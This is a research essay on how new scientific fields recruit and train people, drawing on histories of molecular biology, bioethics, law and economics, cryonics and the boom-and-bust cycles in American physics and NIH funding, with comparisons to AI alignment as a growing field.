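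Even with this support, scientists who moved into molecular biology from physics or biochemistry in the mid-1940s considered the move a gamble, according to *A report on scientific branch creation*. Weaver's programme had by then been running for more than ten years. According to FreakTakes, Szilard took the phage course in 1947 but was still unsure a year later whether such a young field was too risky to enter, even though he was a famous physicist with far less to lose than a new PhD.

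Historians disagree about how much credit the phage group deserves. In *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, a review of Summers's 2023 history, Arun (2024) points out that the best-known early accounts, including a book by Hayes, are tributes to Delbrück and a few others. That is a reason for caution about Hayes's recruitment figures, though a tribute is more likely to overstate a course's influence than to miscount its students. Summers includes lesser-known members of the group and phage researchers in other countries. He records that the group left out lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside its host, because it interfered with their agenda. Concentrating on a few organisms made newcomers' work comparable, but the group neglected phenomena that those organisms didn't show.

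Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, doubts that there was a single revolution, or even a single field. Weaver applied the term "molecular biology" to the broad use of new instruments in biology, such as William Astbury's X-ray studies of wool protein at Leeds. The molecular biology of the 1950s was narrower and centred on DNA. Olby also notes that it had few of the usual signs of a discipline, and no societies or international congresses of its own. A publisher, not the scientists, proposed the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, which appeared in 1959. One biochemist called the newcomers "biochemists practising without a licence". Biochemistry departments absorbed much of their work, so recruits could find jobs in more places than a separate discipline could have offered.

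### Mullins's four stages

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) used the phage group to build a general account of how specialties form. Harvey (2012) explains the account's four stages in *Social Research Glossary*. They differ in how many people are involved and how those people are connected. The last column below matches the phage group's history to these stages.

| Stage | Who belongs and how they are connected | Phage group |
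|---|---|---|
| Paradigm group | Two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way, and who may not know each other | Delbrück and Luria before they met in late 1940 |
| Network | Pairs and threes in regular contact, who recruit one another and take on a few students | Delbrück, Luria and Hershey from 1943, then the first summer courses |
| Cluster | Three or more PhDs with graduate students at one or a few institutions, aware of themselves as a group | Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech from 1947 |
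| Specialty | A regular process of training people and hiring them into posts that belong to the field | Molecular biology laboratories in several countries by the 1960s |

Recruitment methods change at each stage. Network members bring in people they meet, so a visit to Nashville or a summer by the sea can matter a lot. A cluster grows mainly through students, whom Mullins thought important because only a few scientists in any field ever have doctoral students, and those few usually do most of the research. A specialty can recruit strangers because it advertises jobs, but it loses some community spirit, which Harvey describes as the penalty for success. Alignment research has several clusters and a growing number of advertised jobs, but it hasn't fully reached the last stage because its training still depends heavily on short programmes that funders could stop.

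Mullins thought that most groups never get that far. To succeed, a group needs a research programme, a place to train students, an organiser, and money. Harvey objects that the evidence for applying the model to other fields is a few unsystematic examples, and that Mullins didn't try to explain why some groups get money and others don't. The stages therefore describe successful groups well, but they can't predict which groups will succeed.

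### Bioethics

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as when doctors may withdraw treatment or who should get a scarce organ. Until the 1960s, American doctors regarded such questions as theirs to decide. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how they lost control of the subject. Muehlhauser wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for funding research on the risks of advanced AI.

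Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, created a demand for ethical analysis. Most doctors saw such analysis as a distraction from medicine. Theologians, philosophers and others began to study the ethical questions full-time, and they were the experts available when government commissions and courts needed them in the 1970s and 1980s.

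Private money made full-time work in bioethics possible. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969, drew on the Rockefeller Foundation, individual donors and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities. Its founders had expected to employ four or five people at most, but it soon had staff researchers, a visiting scholars programme and the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It also built a research library and edited an encyclopedia of the subject. Early staff members wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard textbook.

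Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks this probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. Of the five factors, funding did the most to bring people in, because it paid for posts that hadn't existed. It also lowered career risk, since a theologian or philosopher who joined an institute had a salary, colleagues and a journal to publish in. A doctor would have had to give up practising medicine to do the same work, and few were interested.

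The field then acquired a steady source of jobs that its donors hadn't paid for. In a 1972 survey of American medical schools, none of the 94 that responded required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent did. The new teachers needed a textbook, and bioethicists had written one. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. In a 1983 survey, only 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals had one, and by 1985 the figure was 60 per cent. The jump may partly reflect a difference between surveys, but the direction is clear. A presidential commission had encouraged hospitals to set up committees and published a model law for doing so.

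The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser finds the most persuasive on the origins of bioethics, emphasises that American medicine left a gap in ethical authority. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret ethical standards, so it had no authoritative position to offer when lawmakers wanted one. Baker supports this with a comparison to Europe, where the same technologies arrived but medical societies had kept control of ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the Dutch authorities without giving bioethicists a major role, and British health officials rationed dialysis by age without consulting them.

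This comparison is better evidence than most single histories because it includes places where the field didn't take off. But the United States also differed from Europe in its courts, private hospitals and foundations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the professional gap. Other historians stress other causes. David Rothman emphasizes new medical technology and research scandals, which made outsiders want oversight of doctors. Tina Stevens sees the field as part of the wider criticism of science in the 1960s.

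The role of money is also disputed. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey thought it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without its private and federal grants. Muehlhauser's impression is that it would have grown much more slowly without them, and that the funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much impact they had. The gap and the funding can both help explain the field's growth. The institutes might have produced only a small academic subject without the gap, as in Europe, and the commissions would have had fewer experts to call on if there had been no institutes.

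### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to study legal rules, such as whether making factories pay for accidents leads them to take sensible precautions. The main history is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser summarises and considers the most impressive of the more than 50 histories in the review. In Teles's account, the subject began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One of its founders, Aaron Director, came to Chicago with money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged from the Volker Fund, a private foundation.

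Early members of law and economics faced unusually little career risk because the field was full of easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered that "doing great work was easy". An economist could spend six weeks on family law and publish several articles arguing that everyone in it was wrong. Baird recalled that major law reviews accepted some of his articles within four days of his having the idea, and he got tenure for pointing out that bankruptcy law ignored the difference between a dollar today and a dollar tomorrow. Ordinary law schools recognized this kind of work immediately, so a young professor didn't have to choose between the new field and a conventional career.

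Henry Manne, a law professor, did much of the recruiting for law and economics and raised much of the money. He set up seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and others that taught law to economists. He also founded the first law-school centre for the subject, in Miami, and later moved it to Emory University and then to George Mason University, where he built the whole law curriculum around the subject. Conferences brought people together to work on particular legal questions. Some of these efforts failed, but several were extremely successful.

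A separate programme taught economics to federal judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of them had attended, including future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. The judges don't count as recruits, because they weren't going to become researchers, but their attendance mattered for the field's prestige and for demand. A lawyer who expects the judge to understand an economic argument has a reason to learn one, and law schools have a reason to teach it.

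Manne's fellowship programme is the closest historical equivalent to today's alignment fellowships, though each fellowship lasted much longer. It used money from the John M. Olin Foundation to support economics students while they took a law degree. Of 33 Olin fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. With only 33 people, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Many economics students want academic careers anyway, so the fellowship's main effect was probably on which department they joined. That still made a difference to the field, because an economist in a law school can teach future lawyers and vote on hiring.

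In the early 1980s the Olin Foundation began funding law and economics programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Pennsylvania, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto followed between 1986 and 1989. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million, more than $9 million in 2017 dollars.

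Teles attributes this to prestige spreading from the top, which is probably part of the explanation. But Olin paid for the later programmes too, so the schools were responding to money as well as to their rivals, and we can't tell from the history how much each mattered. The history does show that it was sensible to fund the most prestigious schools first, because a grant to Yale puts pressure on less prestigious schools and not the other way round.

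Business also helped law and economics in a way few fields could copy. Muehlhauser argues in his review that neoliberalism, the wider movement for free markets and limited government that Hayek led, may have succeeded mainly because its policies benefit large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Some backers of law and economics shared those interests. But he notes that many practitioners leaned left or simply wanted law to rely more on evidence.

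Historians still disagree about whether neoliberalism was chiefly a movement of ideas or, as its critic David Harvey argues, a political project of the corporate class. If law and economics grew mainly because business interests supported it, Manne's seminars and the Olin centres are a less promising model than they seem for a field without rich natural allies. Teles's account makes that explanation less likely, because other projects with similar backing did badly.

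The first conservative public-interest law firms, which brought court cases to advance a cause, were one such project. Their founders organised them by region, so they depended on local businessmen, who dropped free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, another conservative donor, criticising this model and most of the movement's other legal work. He advised donors to compete in universities and to put long-term ideas ahead of quick results. By the 1990s many foundations had moved their money, and a second generation of firms had much more success before the Supreme Court. Law and economics had followed most of Horowitz's advice from the start.

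Teles warns against copying the successful organisations, because they addressed weaknesses particular to their time. He also argues that networks formed as a by-product of events that people attended for other reasons. Professors and judges came to Manne's seminars because the discussion was stimulating. An event held only to recruit them would probably have attracted fewer. Physicists seem to have gone to Cold Spring Harbor for much the same reason.

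Teles and FreakTakes draw opposite lessons about how a donor should spend. Weaver put most of his budget into one field for two decades and kept about a fifth for exploring other subjects. The conservative donors, in Teles's account, spread their money, watched what happened, and trusted their own judgement of the people involved more than numerical measures. The two approaches overlap, since Weaver also explored and donors in both cases were patient. Two of the three fields took more than fifteen years to win wide acceptance, and a funder who judged the phage group by its first meeting, in 1947, would have seen only eight people.

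### Choosing the cases afterwards

Muehlhauser concludes that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. For academic fields, they include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. The three histories fit this conclusion, as does the history of American geriatrics, the medicine of old age, in which the Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Some of the funded projects disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the grants.

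Survivorship bias makes "often" hard to interpret, though, because historians are unlikely to write about a summer course that led nowhere. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. The first criterion makes the cases more relevant to alignment. The second favours fields that became important enough for people to write their histories, or that had enough proud members to write their own. The review includes two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but two are too few to estimate a success rate.

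Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but aimed to spend less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement, and he warned that the shorter studies were more likely to contain mistakes. His review also includes American environmentalism, which grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s without any small group of funders directing it. The obvious methods of growing a field may therefore be neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

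Good timing made a large difference in all three histories, though it is easy to see only in retrospect. Bioethicists happened to be ready when courts and commissions needed experts. Phage researchers had picked an organism suited to finding out what genes are made of, just as other laboratories were developing the tools to do it. Alignment researchers may be in a similar position now that governments and companies want advice on AI, but so were researchers in many fields that have since been forgotten.

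A fairer test would take every field that received, say, summer courses and fellowships in the 1970s and record what became of each, much as Frickel hoped to do for scientific movements in general.

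## Histories of fields that stalled or trained too many people

Nobody seems to have run that test, so the evidence on failure comes from a few fields with documented troubles. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology recruited few scientists, and their proponents fell out with the people they most needed. American physics and biomedical research attracted far more young scientists than there were jobs for. Both were already large, established sciences, but their booms show what can happen when money and enthusiasm draw people into a field faster than it can employ them.

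### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people, according to Muehlhauser. The scientists best placed to work on it were cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things.

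In a 1986 book, Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines called assemblers would build almost anything by bonding atoms together one by one. Chemists were the field's natural recruits.

Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of the two fields had antagonized established scientists in similar ways. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and journalists covered them heavily. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention because they saw no compelling science behind it, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of neighboring sciences. The established scientists responded with what sociologists call boundary work, which means defining what counts as real science and excluding people whose work doesn't qualify.

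Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, gives the most detailed account of this. By his telling, cryobiologists publicly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryobiologists' professional societies passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed their bylaws to keep new ones out. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Cryobiologists wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers as well, urging it to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased, and cites no cryobiologist's version of these events.

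If the account is roughly right, it is easy to see how recruitment suffered. A young cryobiologist who was curious about cryonics could lose their standing in the only profession that would employ them. Cryonics had no jobs to offer them instead, and it depended largely on donors.

Chemists and materials scientists excluded Drexler and also ended up with the word "nanotechnology". The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President George W. Bush signed a law backing it in December 2003. That same month, the magazine Chemical & Engineering News carried a dispute between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who argued that assemblers couldn't work. Drexler was largely absent from the initiative, and the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology. A student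 inspired by Drexler's book who enrolled in a nanotechnology course a few years later would most likely have learned to make new materials.

Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Nobody has revived a preserved person or built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Muehlhauser grants that this might fully explain the slow growth, and says he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference. Doubtful claims could also have caused the quarrels, because people who can't yet demonstrate anything have little to publish except popular books, and scientists will object when such people seem to claim equal standing with them.

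The successful fields help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Law and economics, bioethics and molecular biology all annoyed people in neighbouring fields but grew anyway, because they had law reviews, courts or quick experiments to rely on, while cryonicists and Drexler had nothing comparable.

Doubt about feasibility therefore probably hurt cryonics the most. The quarrels may still have mattered, because they drove away the people most able to find out whether the doubts were justified. A cryobiologist who wanted to measure how badly freezing damages a brain would have had good reason not to call the project cryonics.

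### The boom and bust in American physics

The historian of physics David Kaiser has counted the physicists that American universities trained. Before the Second World War, physics was growing more slowly than chemistry or mathematics. On the eve of the war, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year was on course to double every 18 years. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser 2012) shows that the number doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. The number of American universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

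The armed forces supplied 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, according to figures Kaiser cites in *Cold War Classroom* (2020), a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Physicists had built the atomic bomb, and the government wanted enough of them on hand for the next war.

Fear of the Soviet Union pushed the numbers up further. In the 1950s two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt and Alexander Korol, wrote careful reports on Soviet technical education. DeWitt's tables seemed to show that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States. Both men warned against reading the figures that way, since many Soviet students took correspondence courses with no laboratory work. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. In physics, DeWitt's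 tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

Newspapers, generals and members of Congress repeated "two to three times" without the warnings. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used the figure in speeches without knowing where it came from. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, physicists saw a chance to win money for training, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act the following year. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

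A comparison with Britain suggests that the surge came from American policy rather than excitement about the physics. British physics doctorates also rose sharply just after the war, but in the decade after Sputnik they grew only as fast as British doctorates overall.

The boom ended in the late 1960s for several reasons. Auditors at the Department of Defense questioned whether basic research at universities was worth the money. Students protested against the military's presence on campus, and the army began drafting graduate students, who had previously been exempt. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in spending on defence and education.

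Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job-seekers registered with the American Institute of Physics's placement service. The table shows what followed, with figures for 1968 and 1970 from Optica, a professional society for optics researchers, and the rest from Kaiser.

| Job market | Applicants | Jobs | Applicants per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 1968 | nearly 1,000 | 253 | 4 |
| Physicists, 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
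| Physicists, 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |
| Historians, around 1971 | 2,481 | 188 | 13 |

These ratios probably overstate the shortage, because they cover only jobs that employers advertised through the professional societies' meetings and placement services, and some physicists must have found work through their supervisors. But the trend is too steep to be explained by how jobs and applicants were registered.

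History suffered a similar collapse, as the row for historians shows. Its departments had grown along with the universities, although there had been no Cold War campaign to train more historians. Some of the physicists' trouble therefore came from a general contraction in academic hiring. Physics still fell furthest, with annual doctorates dropping 47 per cent from their 1971 peak to 1980, compared with 39 per cent in history and 8 per cent across all fields.

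### What crowding did to physics

The boom also changed the subject that recruits were joining. Before the war, departments expected doctoral students to know nearly all of physics. A 1928 Berkeley memorandum called for "a good general knowledge of the entire field". Soon after the war, few departments still expected this, and professors argued about what a physicist should have to know. Kaiser's lecture uses quantum theory as an example. Teachers with small classes had asked students to write about what the theory means, but as classes grew, teachers increasingly set calculations, which are quicker to mark.

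Journals grew as fast as the classes. The Physical Review, the main American physics journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, compared it to a neighbourhood grocery that had turned into a supermarket, with the manager hidden upstairs. He advised subscribers who were running out of shelf space to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away.

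Some leading physicists fought against splitting the Physical Review because they thought it would divide physics. Goudsmit's office began printing it in two sections in 1963 anyway, and when members could choose between the sections two years later, only 45 per cent kept taking both. In 1970 it became four separate journals, just as the number of submissions stopped rising.

Physics would surely have become more specialised even without the boom, as most sciences do when they grow. Kaiser argues that the boom sped this up, though he notes that correlations like these don't prove cause. Still, a student who entered physics in 1950 for its breadth would have found a much narrower profession twenty years later.

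### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main funder of basic biological research in the United States. Between 1998 and 2003 its budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. The growth then stopped almost at once. By 2007 the budget bought 10.9 per cent less research than in 2004, according to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009).

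Most of the new money reached young scientists as temporary jobs. In a biomedical laboratory, a senior scientist called the principal investigator wins the grants, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs) do most of the experiments. A postdoc holds a temporary post after the doctorate, meant as training for an independent career. During the doubling, principal investigators hired many more postdocs, but the number of principal investigators barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. By the 2000s Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent to do so.

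The clearest measure of the squeeze is the number of scientists who won their first major NIH grant, which a biologist normally needs to run a laboratory. In 1998, 6,817 people applied for one and 1,484 succeeded. Awards rose to 1,720 in 2003, when the NIH budget finished doubling. In 2006, there were 9,399 applicants and 1,384 awards, fewer than before the doubling began, and the success rate had fallen from 22 to 15 per cent.

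The queue began before the doubling. The ratio of postdocs to tenured professors in the life sciences rose from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. The average age at which scientists won a first grant had been climbing since 1970, when it was 35, and reached 43 in 2005.

The longer trend comes from how laboratories find staff. *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, an opinion article in eLife, argues that using trainees as the workforce made sense in the early 1970s, when there were plenty of permanent posts for them. As those posts became scarce, laboratories kept taking trainees because they were clever and cheap. *How We're Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*, an article in Pacific Standard, reports the economist Paula Stephan's view that universities therefore have a reason to recruit students even when their job prospects are poor.

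In *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) found that universities with more postdocs produced more research across a range of disciplines. The postdocs themselves often did less well. One study they review found that only 17 per cent eventually reached a tenure-track post, the usual route to a permanent professorship. Another found that people who took a postdoc earned substantially less in later jobs than those who skipped it, even though they had been the more productive students. A laboratory can gain from a recruit who would have been better off elsewhere, which is a reason to distrust a field's own estimate of how many people it needs.

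The doubling's effect on science is less clear. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about the same rate as before, but Freeman and Van Reenen admit that nobody knows how many there would have been without the extra money. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a plainer version of their argument in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that scientists sent in more proposals when funding tightened, about two for each award by 2007. The two economists think such competition may push people towards safe, fashionable topics.

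The demographer Michael Teitelbaum recalls, in a passage quoted by Physics World, that Congress had little sympathy for scientists who asked for help with a "funding crisis" when their budget had just doubled.

### Why the surplus arrives late

Students choose a field based on its current job market, but they look for work in it years later. A student who began a physics doctorate in 1963 correctly saw more employers than applicants. By the time they finished, around 1969, there were several applicants for each advertised job.

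The same delay appeared in biology. The NIH budget began to rise in 1998, but the number of life-science doctorates stayed near 8,500 a year until 2004, because students recruited with the new grants were still in training. Laboratories met the initial demand by hiring postdocs from abroad, who were already trained. The number of doctorates then climbed to about 12,000 by 2012, almost entirely after the budget had stopped growing. Over the same years, the share of new science PhDs with no definite job when they graduated rose from 28 to 37 per cent.

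A delay does little harm if a field grows steadily, since there will be jobs for recruits when they arrive. The trouble comes when growth slows. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a formula that economists use for investment in factories. If K is the number of working scientists, I the number hired in a year and δ the share who leave each year, then:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_(t−1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. A funder then decides to expand it by 100 scientists a year for five years. Because the field must also replace the people who leave, it hires 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it reaches 1,500 scientists, it needs only 75 recruits a year. Hiring falls by more than half, although nobody has cut the budget.

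The time it takes to train researchers makes the problem worse. If universities see 170 jobs and enrol 170 students, those students will graduate into a market with 75 openings, and 95 of them will have to find other work. If the funder had spread the same growth over twenty years, hiring would have peaked at 99 a year before dropping to 75. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth for this reason. They also suggest adding a little to each grant for a reserve that universities could use to support researchers when the growth ends.

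Economists have long modelled this process as a cobweb, named after the pattern it makes on a graph of wages against workers. High wages attract students, who enter the job market together and push wages down. The next students stay away, and a shortage follows. The model is plausible, but Kaiser notes that neither it nor its many variants have ever accurately predicted the supply of American scientists and the demand for them. He instead compares the physics boom to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm feeds on itself. Students in the cobweb model respond to real wages, whereas in a bubble they respond to claims of a shortage that people who gain from it have exaggerated and nobody has checked.

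Physics had a second bubble. In 1986 the director of the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, and his colleagues began warning that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. Their projection left out demand. Enrolments rose, helped by President Reagan's defence spending. After the Cold War ended, unemployment among scientists and mathematicians with doctorates went above 10 per cent, and by 2002 the number of physics doctorates awarded had fallen 26 per cent from its peak.

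The cycle seems to repeat. Teitelbaum, in *Falling Behind?* (2014), counts five rounds of alarm, boom and bust since the Second World War. According to Ivanchev (2019), who reviewed the book in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?*, each round lasted one to two decades. A bust deters able students, their absence produces the next alarm, and the alarm brings another surge of funding. Teitelbaum would like independent agencies to judge whether a shortage exists, and suggests limiting how long people can spend as doctoral students and postdocs.

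Since 2017 the NIH has awarded 31 per cent more of its main research grants, yet the number of biomedical postdocs has fallen by 7 per cent, which Ginther and Rosenbloom find puzzling. Students may have heard what happened to their predecessors and learned to take the cycle into account, though better pay in industry could also explain the decline.

A new bust may be under way. Ginexi told a congressional committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that American federal agencies lost 11 scientists with doctorates for every one they hired between 2025 and January 2026, a net loss of more than 4,000. *NIH Director Testifies in Front of LHHS Subcommittee* (FABBS, 2026) reports that in March 2026, members of Congress from both parties described constituents who were reconsidering scientific careers. If those students stay away, the shortage will reach laboratories in the early 2030s.

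### How alignment compares

In 2016 alignment looked much like cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. It was a small field, dependent on donors, whose researchers worried about machines nobody had built. It has since avoided the isolation of those fields, probably because researchers can now test many of its claims on existing models and publish the results at the leading machine-learning conferences. Its situation is now closer to that of physics in the early 1960s. A few companies and donors pay for most of the work and could change their minds quickly, and some of the people who say the field needs more recruits also run the programmes that train them. As in biomedicine, young people do much of the research in temporary posts, and someone who takes one fellowship after another is in much the same position as a long-serving postdoc. But a fellowship lasts months rather than six years, so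 a surplus of researchers should become apparent sooner, and people can leave having lost less time. Many alignment researchers can also program and train models, and for now plenty of employers outside the field will pay for those skills.

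## Controlled comparisons of mentoring, senior arrivals and outreach

At least 30 students of the phage course became recognised researchers in the subject, but some of them would have done so anyway. Estimating how many requires a similar group that nearly took the course but didn't. Economists have found such groups for research training, the arrival of foreign professors, visits by scientists to schools, and mentoring for young academics. Chance decided who took part in the school visits and the mentoring programme, which removes most selection bias. The comparisons for research training and foreign professors depend on a war and a persecution.

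### Research training for young doctors

In *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (2019), Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness studied a programme that the NIH began in 1953. It brought young doctors to the NIH campus for two or three years of research under the institutes' own scientists, with evening courses in basic science. A place counted as military service, so applications soared during the Vietnam War, when the armed forces were drafting about two-thirds of each year's medical graduates. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's infectious-disease institute, recalled that he came "because I didn't have any choice".

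The case is useful because the draft pushed more men to apply. About a fifth of eligible men applied in 1963 and, by anecdotal accounts, nearly four-fifths in 1971, so the later applicants included many who would otherwise have gone straight into medical practice.

The sample is the 3,075 men who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975 and were interviewed, of whom 1,929 joined and 1,146 didn't. Researchers had thought that nobody kept the unsuccessful applicants' index cards, but an archivist found them in 2015. The team traced nearly everyone's career to 2017, when the youngest was 65.

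Both groups had wanted a place and passed the same paper screening, but the men who joined had better records when they applied. They had published an average of 1.0 papers, compared with 0.6 for the others, and 38 per cent belonged to a medical honours society, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues used each man's medical school, planned hospital, earlier papers and other details to estimate p, his chance of joining. In the simplest version, a man who joined gets a weight of 1/p and one who didn't gets 1/(1 − p). Someone who stayed out despite an 80 per cent chance of joining counts as five people, because he stands in for the men with similar records who did join, while someone with a 20 per cent chance who stayed out counts as 1.25. After this weighting, the two groups looked alike on everything in the records. For later outcomes such as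 publications, the team also weighted for the chance that a man had left research straight after training, since clinicians seldom publish.

| Outcome | Joined | Did not join | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | +17 percentage points |
| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | +19 percentage points |
| Papers after training | 78 | 37 | +64% |
| Citations to those papers | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
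| Trainees who later won a major NIH grant | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |

In their abstract, Azoulay and colleagues call participants "twice as likely" to choose research, based on an odds ratio of 2.17. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of this size is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. Before any adjustment, participants were about one and a half times as likely to start in research.

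Over the following decades, the share in research fell by about 17 percentage points among participants and 16 among the others. Most of the lasting difference between the groups therefore already existed at the first job, and the programme seems to have worked mainly by getting people into research.

This also explains much of the extra output. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues repeated the analysis for men whose first job was in research, and some of the effects on output shrank by half.

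Participants also had more trainees who later won the NIH's main research grant. The team counted someone as an applicant's trainee if, around the time of their highest degree, they were first author of a paper on which the applicant was last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. If the effect on mentoring is real, such a programme adds mentors as well as researchers.

The training also changed what kind of research people did. Participants published about 2.2 times as many basic science papers as similar non-participants, about 54 per cent more papers linking laboratory work to disease, and about 54 per cent more clinical trials. The two groups published similar numbers of other clinical papers. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence against selection, since interviewers could hardly have spotted a talent for connecting laboratory and clinical work in men who had mostly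 never done research. That is a fair point about talent, but interviewers could easily have selected candidates who liked laboratory work.

The draft lottery assigned numbers by date of birth, but it couldn't be used to test the programme's effect. Medical students had already deferred their service, so a low number didn't make a man any more likely to join. The team instead calculated that unrecorded differences would have to matter 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as all the recorded ones to erase the results. The team also cites research showing that unstructured interviews predict little. In 1979 a Texas medical school had to admit 50 students it had first rejected after interview, and they did as well as their classmates.

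Some selection probably remains. Adjusting for the recorded differences reduced the raw effects on output by a quarter to a half, so adjusting for a few more facts about each man might have reduced them further. The records also don't show who received an offer, so the comparison group may include men who turned one down because they preferred medical practice. But even if selection explained half of the 17 points, the remaining effect would still be large for two or three years of training, especially since most of the other men got good training too. Participants spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the comparison is between training at the NIH and training at an ordinary hospital or university. A comparison with no research training might have shown a bigger difference.

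### The arrival of senior scientists

Unlike the NIH, a new field often has too few established scientists to teach its trainees, and it can't train its own quickly. The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish academics, which began in April 1933, shows what can happen when senior people suddenly arrive from elsewhere. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

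*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) used patents to measure the influence of émigré chemists. The US Patent Office sorts inventions into classes, such as electrolysis, and the study covered the 166 classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held at least one American patent between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of these classes. In the remaining 106, the only chemists from this group with patents were those who had not emigrated to the United States.

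The method, called difference in differences, compares how much patenting changed in the two groups of classes. In the average émigré class, American inventors took out 149 patents a year before 1933 and 287 afterwards, a rise of 138. In the other classes the average went from 218 to 249, a rise of 30. The second rise shows roughly what would have happened without the émigrés, so the estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 108 patents per class per year. Other factors explain part of that difference, such as the age of the technology and growth in patenting by inventors from countries that received no dismissed chemists. Allowing for these leaves 75 patents, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison classes. The counts exclude the émigrés' own patents.

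This estimate could still be too high if the émigrés chose American fields that were about to boom. It could also be too low, because antisemitic employers kept some of them out of promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, turned down the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he looked too Jewish.

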